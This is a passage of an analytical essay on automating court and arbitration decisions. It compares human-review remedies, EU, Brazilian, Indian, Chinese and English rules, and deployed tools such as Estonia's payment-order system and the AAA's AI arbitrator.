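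The shortage of judges is partly a choice, and a government that declines to pay for more judges cannot simply use the shortage to justify software. Faster decisions also do not help everyone equally. Companies that file thousands of debt claims gain from fast orders, while a tenant behind on the rent may need the delay to find the money. The argument for using software to reduce delays is most persuasive where the person waiting is the weaker party, such as a claimant whose benefits have stopped.

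### From acceptance to legitimacy

Lord Sumption also predicts that people will accept adverse decisions less readily from a machine than from a human. He may well be right, but his prediction concerns perceived legitimacy and does not show, without a further premise, that a court ought to use humans.

Volokh suggests that if the public does not accept a kind of judging, that may be reason enough to reject it, even if the public's views are irrational. A court whose orders people ignore cannot settle disputes. Volokh also notes that such views can change quickly. In American polls, approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26 percent in 1969 to 60 percent in 1978. Public refusal can therefore be a good reason to delay automated judging without ruling it out.

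Public approval is weaker evidence of legitimacy, because it may depend on a false belief. In the experiments on courts, a brief review by a judge closed the gap in perceived fairness. If participants imagined a judge who reads the file and catches mistakes, they approved of a review that many courts would not provide. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, criticises governments for making human oversight central to their rules. Misplaced confidence in its reviewers would make a court more popular without giving it any more right to decide cases.

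People's refusal to accept a machine can also be based on a mistake. In the bail experiment, part of the fairness gap arose because people expected the machine to be less accurate. If the machine is more accurate, that part of the objection should not count, though a court may still have to allow for it until people change their minds.

In *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, Flórez Rojas (2025) distinguishes trust, people's willingness to rely on an institution, from trustworthiness, whether the institution deserves that reliance. On this account, legitimacy requires both social acceptance and normative correctness. Flórez Rojas builds on the philosopher John Danaher, who uses "algocracy" for government by algorithms and fears that it leaves people too little room to take part in decisions. Someone who shares that fear may object without holding any false belief about the software's accuracy.

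Researchers could separate these cases by asking people about a procedure before and after telling them how much the judge really does and how many errors remain. Approval or refusal that people maintain after learning this deserves more respect.

### Automating only the simple cases

Many people would automate simple cases and keep judges for the rest. David Lat, a legal commentator, suggests in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* that courts might try AI in minor cases if all parties consent. Peluso Lopes observes that many backlogged court cases are low in value and complexity, so technology could improve access to justice. Todd Smith, John Howard and Ralph Edezhath, whose paper appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026), look for the parts of a court's work where AI can operate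 without violating due process.

The proposal works only if a court can tell which cases are simple before anyone has decided them. A judge could read every file, but that would use up much of the time the court hoped to save. Software could sort the cases, but it would then decide who gets a human judge, which may matter more to the parties than anything else in the case. A limit based on the amount of money in dispute is predictable and easy to apply, but a low-value case can still be complex.

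A routine claim can also hide an unusual defence. A debt may be too old to enforce, or the company may have sued a different person with the same name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a court receives 10,000 debt claims and 500 of the defendants have a defence of this kind. A program sends 80 percent of those cases to a judge, along with 10 percent of the others:

Cases for a judge = (500 × 0.80) + (9,500 × 0.10) = 400 + 950 = 1,350

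The court saves its judges 8,650 cases, but 100 people with a good defence never reach a judge. Better software may not help much. If only 200 of the 500 mention the relevant fact in their reply, even software that reads the replies perfectly would miss the other 300, who do not know that the age of a debt matters. To find them, the court has to ask every defendant, in words they understand, when they last made a payment, and it has to do this before sorting the cases.

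People without lawyers are the most likely to leave such facts out, and many people in low-value cases have no lawyer. A sum of 800 euros may be negligible to a lender but cover a month's food for a family. Automating low-value cases could therefore leave poor people with software while wealthy people still get judges. Defenders can answer that many poor people now get neither. That is a fair reply where the program offers a real hearing to someone who would have had none, but not where it only helps creditors win undefended claims faster.

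Judges would also lose the chance to notice problems that recur across cases. If 3,000 tenants in one city have the same unlawful clause in their leases, a judge who hears a few of the cases may notice it, but the clause may never come up if software handles all of them as routine arrears.

Complexity is a poor basis for deciding which cases need a human judge. The arguments for a human suggest asking instead whether someone could lose their liberty, home or child, whether the state is a party, whether the law leaves discretion, and whether anyone disputes the facts. A court can answer most of these questions at the start of a case. A yes to any of them is a reason to involve a judge, even if the file is only two pages long. A patent licence dispute between two companies might involve thousands of pages and still be suitable for a program that both have agreed to use.

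### Opt-out, appeal and sampling

Courts that automate a task can give people access to a human without having a judge review every order in advance. They can let parties opt out, allow an appeal to a judge, or have judges check a sample of decisions.

Letting parties opt out of automated judging respects people who object to a machine on principle, but it gives little choice to a claimant who can have a program's decision today or a judge's in three years. The parties may also disagree about whether to opt out. If either can insist on a judge, a debtor can do so just to gain time, and if both must agree to automation, the stronger party can make consent a condition of the original contract. Opting out suits disputes between equals, and it protects people without lawyers only if the court explains the choice and does not treat silence as agreement.

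Appeal and sampling are easier to compare with prior review by counting errors. Suppose a program issues 10,000 orders and 300 are wrong. The reviewing judges overturn 20 percent of wrong orders and 2 percent of right ones, as in the earlier example. Alternatively, a fifth of the people with wrong orders appeal, and all of them win. Or judges re-examine a random 5 percent of the orders, find every error in the sample, and discover that 10 of the 15 come from the same misread box on the claim form:

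| Remedy | Orders that a judge examines | Wrong orders left |
|---|---|---|
| Brief review of every order | 10,000 | 434 |
| Appeal | 60, plus any unsuccessful appeals | 240 |
| Sampling, correcting only the sampled orders | 500 | 285 |
| Sampling, then reopening every case with the same fault | 500, plus the reopened cases | about 95 |

These figures overstate the benefit of appeal and sampling because they leave out mistakes by the reviewing judges. Judges with more time for each case should make fewer mistakes, but they will still make some. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines mostly wealthy parents appealing against low grades that their children were correctly given. Some of those grades would be wrongly raised, and the total number of errors could rise. In the example behind these figures, if judges wrongly allowed a tenth of 600 appeals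 against correct orders, they would add 60 errors and cancel the whole benefit. Huq therefore wants reviewers to look at the tool's overall performance as well as at single cases.

Checking a sample of cases finds errors against people who would never complain, but it doesn't guarantee any particular person a hearing. A painter who thinks the program misread an email gets no help if the sample leaves out that case. An appeal is better for letting people contest a decision and making someone answerable for it, provided that the judge looks at the evidence afresh and can replace the order. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that European data protection law lets people obtain human intervention but sets no standard for the quality of the review. An appeal to someone who glances at the program's reasons and agrees would still be review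 in name only, just at a later stage.

For most small money claims, offering a free appeal and reviewing a sample of orders seems better than having a judge hurriedly sign every order. The court should suspend payment while an appeal is pending and tell the loser in plain words how to appeal. These safeguards are not enough when an order causes harm immediately. A tenant who wins after being evicted may find someone else living in the flat, and a child who has spent a year with the wrong parent cannot get that year back. A judge has to decide such cases before the order takes effect, with enough time to reach a different decision from the program's.

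## How laws and court rules fix the human part for each task

Legislators and senior judges have made rules that limit courts' choice between prior review, appeal and sampling for some tasks. Most of these rules depend on how directly the software contributes to a decision, and hardly at all on how complex the case is. They nearly always leave the final decision to a human but seldom specify what that human has to do.

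### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689; European Union, 2024) places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Point 8 of its Annex III covers AI that helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's summary of the EU's draft guidelines, point 8 does not cover tools that lawyers use for their own clients, because lawyers do not act on behalf of a court.

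Point 8 covers three of the four decision stages, namely acquiring information, analysing it and selecting a decision. It does not distinguish between types of case, so a tool that helps decide the painter's claim for 800 euros is in the same class as one that helps decide who gets custody of a child.

Two provisions narrow the category. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, leaves out purely ancillary administrative work that does not affect justice in individual cases. Its examples include anonymising judgments and communication between staff. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, provided that they pose no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome. The system must also do one of four things:

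- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a human has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The supplier makes the first judgment about whether a system qualifies and must document that judgment.

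The Act applies only to AI, and its definition leaves out software that only follows rules written entirely by people. The Act would therefore not cover a form like the faulty British maintenance calculator, even though people's incomes depended on that form, because the stakes matter under the Act only if the software counts as AI.

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not bind courts yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days before that date an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in Annex III, now apply from 2 December 2027. Courts can therefore buy and use such software for another year before the Act's oversight rules apply.

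### Oversight and automated decisions

Article 14 of the Act mainly covers design, requiring suppliers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, reject or override it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the court that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

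These articles protect a judge's ability to disagree. They do not require the judge to read the whole file, form a view before seeing the software's answer, or spend a minimum time on each case. A judge with the right training and an "override" button could still approve each order in two minutes. The duty to stay aware of automation bias is welcome, but experiments have found that reviewers who are free to reject an output still miss many of its errors.

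Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

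This rule sorts decisions by stakes, but almost any court order has legal effects, so the rule treats a small fine like a large debt. It also protects only human beings, so if the shop owner trades through a company, the company cannot use Article 22 against an automatic order to pay the painter. For criminal courts, a separate directive prohibits solely automated decisions that harm a person's legal position, unless a law authorises them and gives the person a right to human intervention.

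The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a court might try to avoid the restriction by having a judge sign the system's output. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same logic, an automated draft order that judges nearly always sign unread might count as an automated decision. But the case was about lenders, and a court might treat a judge's signature differently.

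Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR bans automated judges outright. Under Recital 61 of the AI Act, final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity", but a recital creates no duty by itself, and the Act's list of prohibited practices does not mention automated judging. The GDPR allows a national legislature to authorise automated judging with safeguards. The strongest barrier may therefore be a country's constitution, especially if it guarantees a hearing before a judge.

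### Three tasks under the EU rules

Software that removes names from judgments before a court publishes them is not high-risk under the EU AI Act, because it does not help anyone interpret facts or apply law, and recital 61 lists this task as an exception. Article 14 of the Act therefore does not require human oversight. Neither does Article 22 of the GDPR, because removing a name is not a decision about the person.

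The task can still cause harm. If the software misses one name in a judgment about sexual abuse, neighbours may learn who the victim is, and no later correction can undo this. The court also remains responsible for protecting personal data under the rest of the GDPR. Having a person check family and sexual offence cases would be sensible, even though neither article requires it.

Summarising a case file is much harder to classify. A summary helps a judge to research and interpret the facts, so point 8 seems to apply, but Article 6(3) could exempt it if it merely prepares for the judge's assessment. In May 2026 the European Commission published its reading of these provisions for consultation in the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The draft's examples of exempt tasks include classifying documents, reorganising information and supplying legal references,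 according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

In the painter's case, a program that lists the contract, the invoice and the emails by date would probably qualify for an exemption. But if it reports that "the owner objects to a tenth of the work", it has interpreted the email, and the judge may never look at the original. This summary can influence the outcome, so it is probably high-risk. An exemption is easier to justify for undisputed history, such as the dates of earlier hearings, or for an appeal where another court has already settled the facts.

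Under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, though a high-risk system needs it to comply with the rules. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the classification by promising that a judge will check the summary. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* adds that the exemption is unavailable for complex configurations that materially influence high-risk decisions. This could make it hard for a supplier to split one program into a harmless "summary" part and a part that recommends rulings.

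If the tool that writes the summary is high-risk, its supplier has to make oversight possible. The tool could link each sentence to the page it came from, which would help a judge catch sentences that misstate the file. Links would not show which documents the summary left out, so the judge would also need a full index of the file.

Proposing a sentence is the easiest of the three tasks to classify. Suppose a shoplifter stole goods worth 300 euros and has two earlier convictions, and software proposes a short suspended sentence. The software applies the law to concrete facts and is meant to influence the result, so it is high-risk and the exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply.

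If the software also estimates how likely the shoplifter is to steal again, it may be profiling, which would be a second reason the exemption doesn't apply. The Act also prohibits predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. This ban has applied to courts since February 2025, but the oversight duties don't take effect for another year.

From December 2027, the judge must be able to understand the limits of the software's proposed sentence and reject it, and the court must provide the training to do so. The separate directive for criminal cases prevents a sentence from taking effect without human involvement unless national law allows it. But the software may still show its proposal before the judge has thought about the case, and a judge who agrees with the proposal does not have to explain the sentence any differently from one reached alone.

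### The lists in Brazil and India

Brazil has sorted court tasks in more detail than the EU. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts, set out low-risk, high-risk and prohibited uses of AI in its *Resolução Nº 615* (2025), which has been in force since mid-2025.

India has no final national rules yet. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) appeared as a draft in June 2026, with comments open until 15 July. The Hindi newspaper Jagran still called it a draft in November. Under the draft, even permitted uses would need written approval from a committee or body led by senior judges.

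The three sets of rules treat the same tasks as follows:

| Task | EU AI Act | Brazil | India (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymising judgments | Not high-risk | Low risk | Permitted |
| Summarising documents | Probably high-risk if it interprets disputed facts | Low risk if a person supervises | Permitted, with verification |
| Drafting text for a ruling | Exempt if it only polishes a finished text | Low risk if the judge instructs it and settles the final version | Needs specific approval, apart from standard forms |
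| Concluding how the law applies to the facts | High-risk | High-risk | Advisory only |
| Predicting whether someone will reoffend | High-risk, or banned if based solely on profiling | Banned as a basis for judicial decisions | Banned |

Brazil's rules treat using AI to draft a judge's reasoning as low-risk and using it to reach a conclusion as high-risk. Suppose a painter leaves one wall unfinished. A judge who asks the software to explain why this justifies taking a tenth off the bill is making a low-risk request. Asking how much the painter should receive is high-risk, because the software then reaches a conclusion about how the law applies and what the damage is worth. The same program may handle both requests and produce nearly the same paragraph.

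Brazilian judges may use a commercial language model under their own subscription if their court offers no suitable tool, but not for any high-risk purpose. The distinction between high-risk and other uses is hard to enforce, because a judge can ask for arguments on both sides and then pick the better one. Still, it depends on who makes the choice, which a division by stage cannot account for.

Brazil's rules also depend partly on whether the parties are in dispute. Software that assesses evidence is high-risk under the relevant item only in contested proceedings, so that item would not cover an agreed divorce.

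India's draft would require safeguards in proportion to a task's nature, complexity and risk, but it attaches a definite consequence only to risk. Courts would have to have a human in the loop and independent oversight where the risk to liberty, a lawful right or the integrity of the outcome is greater. A tax calculation would not trigger these safeguards just because it is complicated, but it might if it put the taxpayer's rights at greater risk.

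The bans on predicting reoffending are much broader than the EU's. India's would also cover flight risk and bail, which would rule out scores like the one in the American field trial. Such a ban protects defendants from scores that are often wrong, but it also gives up the possible gains seen in the New York bail simulation. Judges will still make these predictions, but without a formula that anyone can test.

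Some Indian courts have set their own rules on AI without waiting for national ones. On 4 April 2026 the Gujarat High Court barred AI from adjudication and the preparation of judgments but allowed it to help with research and drafting (Prasad, 2026, *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*). Two days later the Punjab and Haryana High Court prohibited its judicial officers from using tools such as ChatGPT for legal research or judgments (LatestLaws, 2026, *'Judicial Reasoning cannot be Outsourced to AI'*). Both courts wanted to protect judicial reasoning, but they disagreed about whether it includes legal research.

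### China, England and Wales, and international guidelines

China applies one broad limit to all cases, whatever their type or stakes, instead of listing dangerous tasks. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) forbid AI to decide any case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. They otherwise encourage the use of AI at nearly every stage, from reviewing evidence and finding similar cases to generating legal documents. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reports that the court repeated the limit in March 2026.

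Two of the uses that China encourages could weaken the judge's role without breaking this rule. Software that automatically separates simple cases from complex ones influences how much attention each case gets. Other software warns when a ruling departs from the usual standard. Judges have the right to ignore AI, but a judge who expects a warning for every unusual sentence may stop giving unusual sentences. Brazil classes software that detects such departures as low-risk, provided it does not replace human assessment, and the EU can exempt it.

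England and Wales rely on guidance and the responsibility of individual judges. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, commits to AI that will "support but not replace judicial decision-making", with strict safeguards and robust testing. It guides senior judges' work with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice on pilots, training and oversight.

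The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's separate *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) gives advice on particular tasks and also applies to clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff. According to Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, the guidance describes AI as potentially useful for summarising long texts and for administration, but advises against using it for legal research or analysis. The Lithuanian respondents chose almost the reverse, accepting more automation in searching than in later work. The guidance reflects flaws in current tools, such as inventing cases, so it could change as the tools improve.

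The international guidelines do not bind courts. The Council of Europe's *European Ethical Charter* for AI in judicial systems (2018) sorts uses into four groups, ranging from those it encourages, such as better search of case law, to those it treats with "the most extreme reservations", such as profiling individuals in criminal cases. The groups reflect both the kind of task and the stakes. UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025) offer general principles, including human oversight and auditability, which each court has to turn into working rules.

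### What a reviewer has to do

Brazil's resolution is the most specific about review. A judge who uses a language model must guide the model and interpret, verify and revise its output, and remains fully responsible for the decision. The system must let the judge examine the output in detail, along with the data, premises and method behind it. These duties would rule out signing an order unread. But the resolution sets no minimum depth of review, so a judge could still verify a summary by skimming it for obvious mistakes.

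India's draft defines a human in the loop as mandatory review, supervision and verification by a person with final authority. For sentencing, it adds that the judge must evaluate the matter independently. Requiring this is stricter than letting the judge override the software, because a judge who merely finds nothing wrong with the software's proposal has not evaluated the matter independently.

The same draft allows the officer responsible for an AI tool to skip verification if they record their reasons in writing. This exception is not limited to administrative work, although other provisions would still protect the final decision. A judge might therefore accept an unchecked summary of the evidence, which would shape their view of the facts even if they then evaluated the case independently. Limiting the exception to transcription, scheduling and similar tasks would prevent this.

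The draft handles administrative tools better, because it does not require staff to verify each output if the court's AI office certifies that the tool is reliable. This saves work where mistakes are easy to fix, and it makes someone answerable for the tool as a whole. The approach would suit anonymisation less well, because a published name may be impossible to take back.

Elsewhere, the main safeguard is holding people responsible for mistakes afterwards. The UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025) reports that Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, stresses judges' personal responsibility for all material produced in their name. China also holds the decision-maker accountable. Responsibility gives judges a reason to be careful only when someone is likely to discover the mistake, and the painter who loses 80 euros because of a bad summary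 may never find out why.

### Who checks

In the EU, suppliers of high-risk court systems generally assess their own compliance with the AI Act before selling them. National authorities can investigate later, but they must not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. Data protection authorities face a similar limit under the GDPR. These restrictions protect judges from government pressure, but they also make it easier for an outside authority to test whether the software allows proper review than whether a particular judge carries it out.

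Brazil requires regular audits and continuous monitoring of high-risk systems. Courts must publish the conclusions of their impact assessments and report incidents to a national committee within 72 hours. Lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society have seats on that committee, but only the members from the judiciary can vote.

Courts in Brazil must also record how much human supervision contributed to a high-risk system's results. Their systems automatically log the use of generative AI in drafting rulings. Auditors could use these records to look for judges who accept nearly all of the AI's output. The resolution does not require anyone to measure how often judges overturn wrong outputs and how often they overturn correct ones.

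India's draft would require courts to audit every system themselves at least once a year, and would bar them from sharing source code or data with an outside auditor. This protects confidential files and makes it harder for a company to influence the audit, but it fits poorly with the draft's demand for "independent oversight" of riskier uses. Courts could instead let outside experts test the software on court premises, using invented cases.

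China's opinions call for AI systems to be open to examination and evaluation, and for ethics and security reviews, but set no timetable. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford notes that China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings and that training is not mandatory. A judge there may have the right to reject an AI output without having learned when to do so.

### The rules and public opinion

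The rules fit public opinion best on the question of who decides. Most respondents in the Lithuanian survey seemed to want software to assist and the judge to decide at every stage. Brazil's distinction between drafting on instructions and reaching a conclusion fits this preference well, as does the way India's draft treats sentencing proposals.

Laws and court rules match public opinion least well on summaries. Brazil classes them as low-risk, India's draft permits them, and the English guidance describes them as potentially helpful. But in the British tribunal experiment, an AI summary of the documents made the process seem far less fair. Part of that effect may come from unfamiliarity with the tools, and one experiment on benefit appeals is not enough to decide how every court should classify summaries. Still, people have good reason to object, because a summary can change which facts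 a judge considers. The EU's exemption depends on whether a tool materially influences the outcome, so it suits summaries better than a list that treats them all alike.

No set of rules has a separate category for divorce or custody, where people in the Japanese survey most wanted a human. India's draft comes closest because it emphasizes the stakes of a case, which would include a parent's rights, but this emphasis would apply equally to many property disputes. The mismatch matters less than it seems, because the survey found only small differences between kinds of dispute, and a rule based on what people stand to lose is easier to justify to them than one based on how emotional their case appears.

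Public opinion may also put too little pressure on courts to review outputs properly. In the American experiments, even a brief review closed the overall fairness gap, so a legislature could satisfy most people by merely requiring a human in the loop, without making decisions more accurate. Concern about errors has to motivate detailed duties like Brazil's, because the public may not demand them.

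People can object only to uses they know about. India's draft would require courts to tell the parties when AI materially assists with analysing documents or managing their case. In Brazil, courts must tell people in general terms that they use AI, but each judge decides whether to mention it in a ruling. An internal log records the use either way, so the court's auditors may know that AI helped write a ruling even when the parties do not.

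## How far courts and arbitrators have automated so far

Almost every system that courts and arbitrators now use leaves the final decision to a human, as most of the rules require. *Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution* cites a count of 125 AI and "cyberjustice" tools in use or on trial across Europe, but most of these only assist people.

The most detailed inventory, Sargeant's July 2026 review for the Nuffield Foundation, mapped 45 tools in or close to the UK justice system, of which 27 were live, 12 were in pilots and 6 were exploratory. At least 28 use a large language model. Judges, officials, lawyers and advisers use 29 of the tools. The other 16 are for the public and mostly provide legal information or help with documents. The 12 tools used in courts and tribunals are all internal and do jobs such as transcription, scheduling and anonymisation.

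Only 7 of the 45 tools have a published evaluation. A randomised trial of one of the other 38, a chatbot that gives housing advice, should produce results in spring 2027. Even among the 27 live tools, 22 have no published evaluation, though some may have had unpublished internal tests.

Developers say that a person reviews the output of 17 tools and that nobody reviews the output of 10. They do not make clear whether anyone reviews the output of the other 18. Sargeant found no British evaluation that tested whether human oversight of a deployed tool works in practice, so outsiders cannot tell how often people correct these tools.

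### Transcripts, names and summaries

Transcription involves the least automation of a judge's own work. Estonian courts use a system called Salme, which turns speech at a hearing into text within seconds. Staff first enter who will attend so that the software can tell the voices apart. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) reports that Salme is about 92 percent accurate and that clerks correct the text where necessary. If that means 92 words in 100 are right, a 10,000-word transcript would contain about 800 wrong words for a clerk to find. Most will be harmless, but a missing "not" could reverse what a witness said.

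Correcting AI drafts can take as much time as the software saves. Sargeant describes a pilot in which an English police force used AI to write witness statements. The tool did not shorten calls or reports, because staff had to correct invented details, poorly connected accounts and an overly formal style.

Krat, Estonia's software for anonymising judgments, at first misidentified names, addresses and personal identification numbers, so court staff had to check its output. It also had trouble with clues that reveal who someone is without naming them. Its error rate fell over time.

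English judges have also reversed these roles by using AI to check their own work. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, says that they use it to look for combinations of details that could identify someone and that they have overlooked. Birss has also used Microsoft's Copilot to find inconsistencies in draft judgments. If the software misses something, the judge is no worse off than before, unless the judge has started to check less carefully.

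Summaries affect the decision more. In a Home Office pilot, software summarised asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. Officials with a summary spent 23 minutes less reviewing each transcript, a saving of 32 percent. Some said the summaries saved little time when they did not show where in the transcript each point came from. In a second pilot, a tool that searches policy documents saved 37 minutes per case. Officials reported these times themselves, and the two pilots measured different work. Still, the search tool seems to have saved at least as much time as the summaries, and it leaves officials to read the source.

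Judges in England and Wales have had access to Copilot since April 2025, but no one has published an evaluation of its use in the courts. In a government department's trial of Copilot, staff reported saving 0.8 hours per task when summarising research, but those in legal roles said it did little for their core work. The trial found no evidence that the department became more productive overall.

There seem to be no figures on how many parties object to an AI summary of their file or appeal because of one, so we cannot yet compare the low fairness ratings in the British tribunal experiments with what real litigants do.

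### Drafts in Shenzhen

The Intermediate Court in Shenzhen uses AI much more widely. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) reports that the court's system covers 85 steps in handling a case and almost all civil and commercial cases. The judge still decides first, then the model drafts the reasons and the judge revises them.

This system is the clearest exception to the idea that courts automate only simple cases, because it covers nearly all commercial disputes, which must include some that are large, technical and bitterly contested. The court can use it so widely because the judge is supposed to choose the result. Help with drafting may even save the most time in complicated cases.

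It is unknown whether the judges' revisions amount to more than nominal review. There seem to be no public figures on how often they rewrite a draft, how often they change their decision after reading one, or how often a party objects. The most useful figure would be how often a judge drops the original decision because the drafted reasons are unconvincing. Zhang and Xu mention notable gains in efficiency but say the court's management still has deep concerns.

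### An arbitrator that proposes the result

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private organisation that provides arbitrators, has software that proposes the outcome of a case. It launched the tool on 3 November 2025, as announced in its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The tool handles only two-party construction disputes that the arbitrator can decide from documents, which excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. The AAA began with these disputes because there are many of them and the parties value speed, according to LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025).

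A case goes through the following steps, which the AAA describes on its page *AI Arbitrator*:

1. The parties submit their documents, and the software summarises them.
2. The parties check the summaries. They also check or edit the software's account of the issues and its analysis.
3. A human arbitrator reviews the analysis and the parties' comments, and evaluates the outcome.
4. The human arbitrator issues the award.

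The software also drafts the award. The human arbitrator may revise or reject its analysis, as Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, explains.

In the second step, the parties can correct the software's summary before the arbitrator sees it. Most court summaries lack this check, so a judge who reads only the summary may not notice a mistake. Suppose the painter and the shop owner used this procedure, and the software wrongly described the owner's email as a complaint about the whole paint job. The owner knows what the email meant and has 800 euros at stake, so the owner would probably correct the mistake. The step works less well for a party without a lawyer, who may not notice that a legally important fact is missing.

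The AAA says that the tool cuts costs by 35 to 45 percent and time by 20 to 25 percent. But Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports the AAA's time figures as 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40 to 50 percent. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the tool had not produced its first award by March 2026, so neither claim could be checked against a finished case.

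Use of the tool is voluntary, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes, and slow uptake could reflect caution rather than rejection of AI decisions. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found that lawyers were interested but that many did not want to go first. Even a lawyer who trusts the software has reason to be cautious, because a winning party needs an award that a court will enforce, and enforcement of these awards is largely untested (KJK, *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator*, 2026).

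Both sides also have to agree to use the tool, so its rate of use can be low even when a fair number of individual parties would accept it. If a hypothetical 30 percent of parties would accept it and each side decided independently, both would accept in only 9 percent of disputes (0.30 × 0.30). Measuring actual acceptance would require data on how many parties received the offer and which of them refused, and the AAA does not seem to have published any.

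In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, which did not involve the AAA's tool, a party challenged an award on the ground that the arbitrator had handed over part of the job to AI. According to Bloomberg Government, this is the first time a party has asked a court to decide whether AI-assisted drafting amounts to handing over the job. The AAA's tool should be less open to that objection because both parties agree to its use beforehand.

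### Estonia's "robot judge" and its payment orders

Estonia's justice ministry did not ask for a "robot judge" to decide small claims, although *Wired* reported in March 2019 that it had. Other outlets repeated the story, including the World Economic Forum in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019). The ministry's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls the *Wired* article misleading and denies that the public sector ever had such a project "or even an ambition" for one.

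Estonian courts have used a semi-automatic procedure for payment orders since 2006, as the Estonian judge Härmand (2023) explains in *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements*. A creditor enters a claim of up to 8,000 euros in a national online system. The software tracks the deadlines, prepares the order from the information the parties supplied, and sends it out. Court staff check that the court has jurisdiction and that the debtor receives the papers. Nobody needs to sign the documents the software generates, and the creditor can enforce the order like a judgment.

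This is the most automated of these systems, although it needs no modern AI. Sargeant's inventory largely leaves out software that only follows fixed rules, so a similar British system might not have appeared in it. Counting AI tools is therefore a poor way to measure how far courts have automated.

If the painter applies for an order and the shop owner does not respond, the painter gets the order. If the owner objects because the wall is unfinished, the claim can go to ordinary proceedings before a judge. The software does not work out who is right in either case. The procedure works because many debtors have no defence or do not raise one.

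Luha, an analyst at the ministry, gives the outcomes for 2025:

| Outcome | Debt claims | Alimony claims |
|---|---|---|
| Order granted | 21,451 (63%) | 397 (43%) |
| Moved to ordinary proceedings | 7,497 (22%) | 344 (37%) |
| Closed | 4,236 (12%) | 179 (19%) |
| Dismissed | 750 (2%) | 12 (1%) |
| Total | 33,934 | 932 |

These are the best available figures on what people do when a court automates a decision. The share of cases that moved to ordinary proceedings is only a rough guide to how often debtors object. Some cases may have moved for another reason, such as trouble delivering the papers, and some creditors may have dropped the claim because the debtor objected.

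Alimony claims moved to ordinary proceedings much more often than debt claims. That fits surveys in which people wanted a human more for family disputes, but it is weak evidence of that preference. Former partners may disagree more about what one owes the other, while someone with an unpaid phone bill often has nothing to dispute. Still, the procedure ended in an order without a trial in 397 alimony cases, which shows that a court can automate part of a painful area of law.

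The figures do not show that debtors accept the software. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, the court tells parties about the fast procedure, but the official description does not expressly say that software helps produce the first decision. A debtor who stays silent may agree with the claim, not understand the letter, or have given up. A debtor who objects is probably disputing the debt rather than the use of software. Luha gives no appeal rate for these orders, although appeal courts reviewed 4.8 percent of ordinary civil cases.

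Debt claims under the procedure took 60 days on average and alimony claims 39, while ordinary lawsuits that a judge decided on the merits took 385. The lawsuits were harder, so automation explains only part of the difference. Speed matters to Estonians who use the courts. Chief Justice Kõve (2026) reports in *Õigus- ja kohtusüsteemi areng* (The Development of the Legal and Court System) that court presidents received 196 requests for disciplinary action against judges in 2025, more than half of which were about delay.

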